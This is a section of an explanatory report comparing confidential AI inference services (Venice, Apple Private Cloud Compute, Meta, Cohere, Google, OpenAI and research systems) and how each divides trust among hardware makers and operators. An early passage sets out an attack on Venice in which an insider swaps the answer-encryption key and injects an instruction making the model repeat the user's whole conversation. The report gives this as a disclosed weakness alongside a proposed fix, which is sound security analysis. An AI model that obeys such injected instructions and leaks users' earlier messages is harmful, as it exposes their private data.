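Venice resells AI models that run on other companies' machines and offers two levels of protection. At the lower level, the model runs in a TEE, but Venice acknowledges in its documentation that it receives the prompt in plain text. At the higher level, the user's device encrypts the prompt before sending it, and Venice says "only the TEE can decrypt" it.

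The answer has to be encrypted too, so the user's device sends the TEE a public key. A researcher known as KTibow found that this key is sent as a plain header next to the encrypted prompt, and Miller adds that Venice's server rewrites the header on every request. Anyone who controls that server could substitute their own key. The TEE would then encrypt the answer for them, and they could read it, encrypt it again for the user and pass it on.

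The prompt is also at risk. KTibow wrote on 25 November that Venice or Phala could add an instruction telling the model to repeat the whole conversation. The answer would then contain the user's earlier messages, and whoever had replaced the key could read them without breaking the encryption around the prompt. KTibow described a weakness that an insider or intruder could use, but did not report a known theft.

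In such an attack, the hardware would protect the prompt in memory and run the approved program correctly. The weakness is in the message format, which NEAR AI designed and Phala kept as an older option. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose encrypting both prompts and answers between the user and the TEE, and they warn that an attacker near the TEE can alter any unencrypted traffic. If the user's device encrypted the answer key and the whole conversation as one message with a tamper check, Venice's server couldn't change the key or add an instruction.

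A program that compares attestation measurements can't detect this problem, because the flawed code is the published code. Attestation does let a human reader identify which code to study, but volunteers had reviewed this code four times since March without finding the flaw. Miller did one of those reviews, and Juraj Bednar, who had built a local program for encrypting Venice requests, did two.

### Who reads the code

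Reproducible builds and logs can prove that a machine runs code that is open to inspection. NEAR AI's and Venice's users also needed someone to read that code who understood how the parts could be misused together. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack. Both NEAR AI's and Phala's systems are built on dstack, and therefore so is Venice's encrypted service. Miller also knows of no private inference provider that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

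Because of that common toolkit, the three cases are weaker evidence about private inference in general than three unrelated failures would be. They come from a small group of companies that share code and, in Venice's case, a message format.

Larger companies can pay for more scrutiny. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that Meta commissioned before launch. The audit found several vulnerabilities that broke the service's privacy model, and Meta fixed them all. The auditors concluded that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability". Venice's unprotected header is another example of this problem. However, Trail of Bits' review of Meta's design didn't find the relay attack that Sardar and colleagues later reported.

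## How do existing services divide the trust?

Every confidential inference service requires its users to trust somebody. Cryptography alone could remove much of the need for trust, but the homomorphic encryption system THOR generates only about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer would take about 25 minutes. That speed comes from *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that compares existing designs and proposes its own. Services available today rely on hardware instead, and they differ mainly in whose dishonesty or mistake would expose a prompt.

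### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, runs smaller models on the device and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). In the original 2024 design, Apple makes the processor, its Secure Enclave (a separate security core that guards keys), the operating system and the inference software. It also runs the servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements:

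1. Stateless computation: a node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards, not even in a log.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technical limits keep the promise, and it doesn't depend on outside parts such as load balancers.
3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
4. Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system.
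5. Verifiable transparency: researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the same software handles real requests.

PCC's ban on privileged access adds protection that a TEE alone does not provide. A confidential virtual machine keeps the host out, but its builders can still leave a way in, as Phala's bypass mode and NEAR AI's open administrative route showed. PCC nodes have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, and only a fixed set of audited logs and metrics can leave the node.

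An Apple device checks a node before it sends anything:

1. It asks a load balancer for nodes and receives a small group that is probably ready to work.
2. It checks each node's certificate, which covers keys rooted in that node's Secure Enclave.
3. It compares the node's attested measurements with a public log of PCC releases.
4. It encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can read it.

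Apple issues the certificate only after a physical inspection. It photographs the components at high resolution during manufacture, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams then recheck the server at the data centre while an outside observer watches. The certificate also works as a custody endorsement, since it should exist only for a server that Apple has examined.

Apple still assumes that a skilled attacker might break into a few nodes, so it tries to make it hard to steer a particular person's requests to them. A relay run by another company hides the device's IP address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. As an invented example, suppose one of 1,000 nodes is compromised and each device encrypts its request to five nodes chosen at random. The compromised node can then read 0.5% of all requests. An attacker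 who wants one person's data has a 9.5% chance of catching at least one of that person's next 20 requests, but would catch all 20 if they could steer them to that node.

### What outsiders can inspect at Apple

Apple publishes the measurements of all PCC code in a log that it can't edit without detection. It also promises to publish the compiled programs for every production release, including the boot firmware, and it gives researchers tools for running them on a Mac. Researchers can confirm which program is running and reverse-engineer it, but they can't rebuild it from source because Apple publishes source code only for some security-critical parts.

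Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's announcement, warned that some risks were "hidden in the fine print". The publication schedule deserves close reading too, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a program after its release enters the log. Users may therefore depend on the program for weeks before any outsider can study it. Apple can't swap the program afterwards, because its measurement is already public. Inspecting the program doesn't verify the silicon, however. If a Secure Enclave reported false measurements, the log would still look normal.

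Outsiders have found at least one serious flaw in PCC. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal, a bug in which a crafted file path leads a program outside its intended folder. Apple paid the researcher, Drinor, $150,000. This is evidence that people can find bugs in PCC without its full source code and have a reason to look. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that provisions PCC. Such an examination tests whether a company's procedures work, which matters because users can't watch Apple inspect its servers.

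### PCC on Google's machines

In June 2026, Apple stopped relying solely on its own hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the most demanding requests will go to Google Cloud, on Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA identifies the GPUs as Blackwell. Apple's own servers continue to handle other requests. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that Apple notifies users about features that use Google's servers. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so its June announcement describes the intended design, which may differ from what ran on the first day.

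Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices trust only programs that it has approved. It counts the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base, whereas most TEE services assume that the host is hostile and try to shut it out. Apple promises to open both to the same inspection as everything else. This is a sensible response to attacks such as TDXRay, in which the host reads prompts by monitoring the cache, but it means that much more code has to be correct.

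Inside the node, a separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys and receives no outside input. An attacker who hijacked the inference program could read the prompts passing through it, but shouldn't be able to steal the key needed for a relay attack. The node also often replaces its shared inference software, which limits how long a hijacking can last.

Apple made two further changes because it no longer makes the hardware. It keeps its own permanent ledger of every Google machine in the PCC fleet. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, it also bases software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone is "not sufficient to break the verification chain".

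A thief with a stolen Intel key could sign a false TDX quote, but would also need a matching statement from the other root, and the machine would have to be in Apple's ledger. A single vendor's failure can still expose a prompt, because the prompt is readable inside both the processor and the GPU. A flaw in either one's isolation could leak it even while both roots correctly report the approved software. Google also has physical possession of the machines. If it attached an interposer to the memory bus, the ledger and the second signature might not reveal it.

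### Meta, Cohere and a small company on Azure

Meta's Private Processing handles AI requests from WhatsApp on AMD SEV-SNP processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Meta writes the software and runs the service but doesn't make the chips. The app checks the attestation while it connects.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on these services, discusses a finding from Trail of Bits' audit of the system about clients receiving different keys. If a server gives one user key A and everybody else key B, any request encrypted with A must come from that user, even though an anonymous relay has hidden the user's address. The client needs a way to confirm that everyone gets the same key.

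The AI developer Cohere offers Model Vault Encrypted, which runs on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere's *Security Model* lists both the cloud company and Cohere itself among the parties that customers need not trust. The customer's software checks an attestation result from Intel Trust Authority, then encrypts the request with a key that the TEE generated. Cohere says its container images are open source and its virtual machine images are reproducible, but acknowledges that some firmware from the chip makers and the cloud company is closed. *Security Model* mentions no outside audit.

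The choice of verifier affects how independent the parts are. On an Intel machine, Intel both makes the processor and verifies the evidence, so the verification service does not independently check Intel. On an AMD machine, the customer depends on AMD's chip and on Intel's verification of it. Cohere offers an optional way to verify the attestation service, but Intel provides that as well.

Cohere acknowledges that side channels, traffic patterns and "deep physical access" remain risks. Its examples of physical attacks are laboratory techniques, such as measuring electromagnetic signals or probing a chip. The memory-bus attacks of 2025 needed much less than a laboratory, so the service may not protect against every physical attack that can be carried out outside one.

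A client can also do the whole check itself. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal app from sol pbc that sends work to confidential machines on Microsoft's Azure. The user's device checks AMD's signature, a fresh statement from the machine's virtual TPM, and the GPU's evidence against NVIDIA's roots. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The app contains the expected values and its source code is public, so the company can't change what the app accepts without visibly sending everyone a new release. Users therefore don't have to trust an online verifier, but they still depend on whoever reads the app's code.

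### Google's own accelerators and OpenAI's pilot

Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD processors with TPUs, AI accelerators that Google designs. *OpenPcc* is inconsistent about whether this design separates the operator from the owner of the hardware root of trust. It describes Google as holding both roles, as Apple does, but its comparison table gives Google the highest rating for separating them.

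In Google's service, AMD vouches for the processor, so Google can't forge that part of the evidence on its own. But Google itself vouches for the TPU, which also has to handle the user's data in readable form, so users have to trust Google's accelerator to keep their data confidential. They also have less to inspect than Apple's users do. According to *OpenPcc*, Google publishes neither source code nor finished programs, so outsiders can examine the system only if Google grants access.

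OpenAI's Private Inference is still a pilot. Faisal reports that it processes prompts in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments" and that the company is adding capacity for a wider release. Faisal's report does not identify the chips or the company that runs the machines, so it does not show how OpenAI divides the trust.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a companion system that looks for misuse. Automated software examines related requests together, because some dangerous plans become visible only across several conversations. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, except that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that tools such as attestation can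 improve safety and privacy together.

Monitoring of this kind deliberately sends information out of the sealed environment, and how much it reveals depends on who defines the categories. OpenAI learns little about a customer's business from an alert labelled "cyberattack", but a category for "plans to buy company X" would reveal the customer's secret. Customers would therefore want attestation to cover the monitoring software and its list of categories, but OpenAI's August announcement doesn't describe such a check.

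### Two research systems

*OpenPcc* aims to reproduce Apple's protections with hardware anyone can buy. Its prototype uses Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. Each node creates a key pair when it starts and includes the public key in a composite attestation token. A gateway stores the token and passes it to clients, which check its signature, its contents and the key before they encrypt a prompt. A third-party relay hides the user's address.

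Storing the token for realistic periods reduces attestation time to a few milliseconds per request, and the rest of OpenPCC's overhead is below 10% of the GPU's computing time. But a stored token describes the node at an earlier moment. The key pair also lasts as long as the node does, so a thief who extracted the private key could probably decrypt every recorded request to that node. The paper's comparison gives OpenPCC full marks on all seven properties, but this is weaker evidence because the same people designed the system and chose the properties.

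EnclaveX, by Schambach and colleagues, addresses a different insider, the administrator of a service managed with Kubernetes, who can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and act as its most powerful user. EnclaveX therefore gives keys to an attested program rather than to the whole machine. A module in the machine's kernel measures the program and signs the result, and a policy service checks the signed measurement before releasing the keys. The kernel also blocks memory dumps.

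The user attests the policy service, which runs in its own TEE, and that service checks everything else. This is convenient, but anyone who takes over the service controls the keys. EnclaveX's threat model also includes physical attacks such as memory probing, but TEE.fail showed that its Intel processor cannot withstand them. Schambach and colleagues measured no significant slowdown from the extra layer compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine.

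### The designs compared

A dagger (†) marks an entry that rests only on the company's own statements.

| Design | Processor root | Accelerator root | Who runs the machines | What the client checks | Code open to outsiders | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC, own servers | Apple | Apple | Apple | Node certificate and public log | Finished programs, some source | Paid flaw report; examination of provisioning controls |
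| Apple PCC on Google Cloud | Intel, with Google's Titan chip also in the design | NVIDIA | Google | Apple's approval of the software† | Finished programs promised† | Bounty programme promised† |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD | NVIDIA | Meta | Attestation during the TLS handshake | Auditors had access | Serious flaws fixed before launch; relay attack reported later |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD† | Google† | Google | Hardware attestation† | No source or finished programs | Only with Google's permission |
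| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Intel or AMD† | NVIDIA† | A cloud company† | Result from Intel Trust Authority† | Container images open, some firmware closed† | None mentioned in its security model |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Not named | Not named | Not named | Attestation† | Not stated | None reported yet |
| OpenPCC | Intel | NVIDIA | Any provider | Composite token and node key | Open-source prototype | None reported |
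| EnclaveX | Intel in the prototype | NVIDIA | Any cloud company | Policy service, which checks the rest | Kernel module promised | None reported |

### One maker or several

When one company makes the whole node, the client has fewer connections between components to check. Apple's original design has no attestation report from a second maker that an attacker could borrow, as the TEE.fail researchers borrowed one from an NVIDIA GPU. Apple is also clearly responsible for its own servers, so it can't leave defending against interposers to another maker, as NVIDIA does.

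But one company can then also forge everything. *OpenPcc* objects that PCC users have to trust the operator that the system is meant to keep out. If Apple, or someone who had stolen its certificate key, certified a false node, that node could report the measurements of an honest release, and the public log wouldn't show anything wrong. The relay would still hide the user's address, but prompts often contain names that could identify the user.

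The benefit of using chips from separate makers depends on what the user already trusts. An iPhone handles the prompt in readable form before encrypting it, and Apple writes the phone's software. If Apple as a whole were dishonest, it could copy the prompt on the phone, and a second chip maker in the data centre wouldn't help. Separate makers would help against a smaller threat, such as a rogue employee who can issue certificates. They are more useful to a hospital that uses Cohere's service from its own computers, because Cohere doesn't control those computers.

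Adding hardware makers doesn't make a leak less likely, but it can make forgery harder if the client requires agreement between independent roots of trust. Most of the designs in the table don't require this. They rely only on Intel or AMD to attest to the processor and only on NVIDIA to attest to the GPU.

Apple says it worked with Google and NVIDIA to handle its most demanding tasks. That is a practical reason for moving to Google Cloud, so the move isn't evidence that Apple now thinks using several makers is safer. The ledger and the second root of trust are meant to replace assurances that Apple used to get from building and inspecting every server itself.
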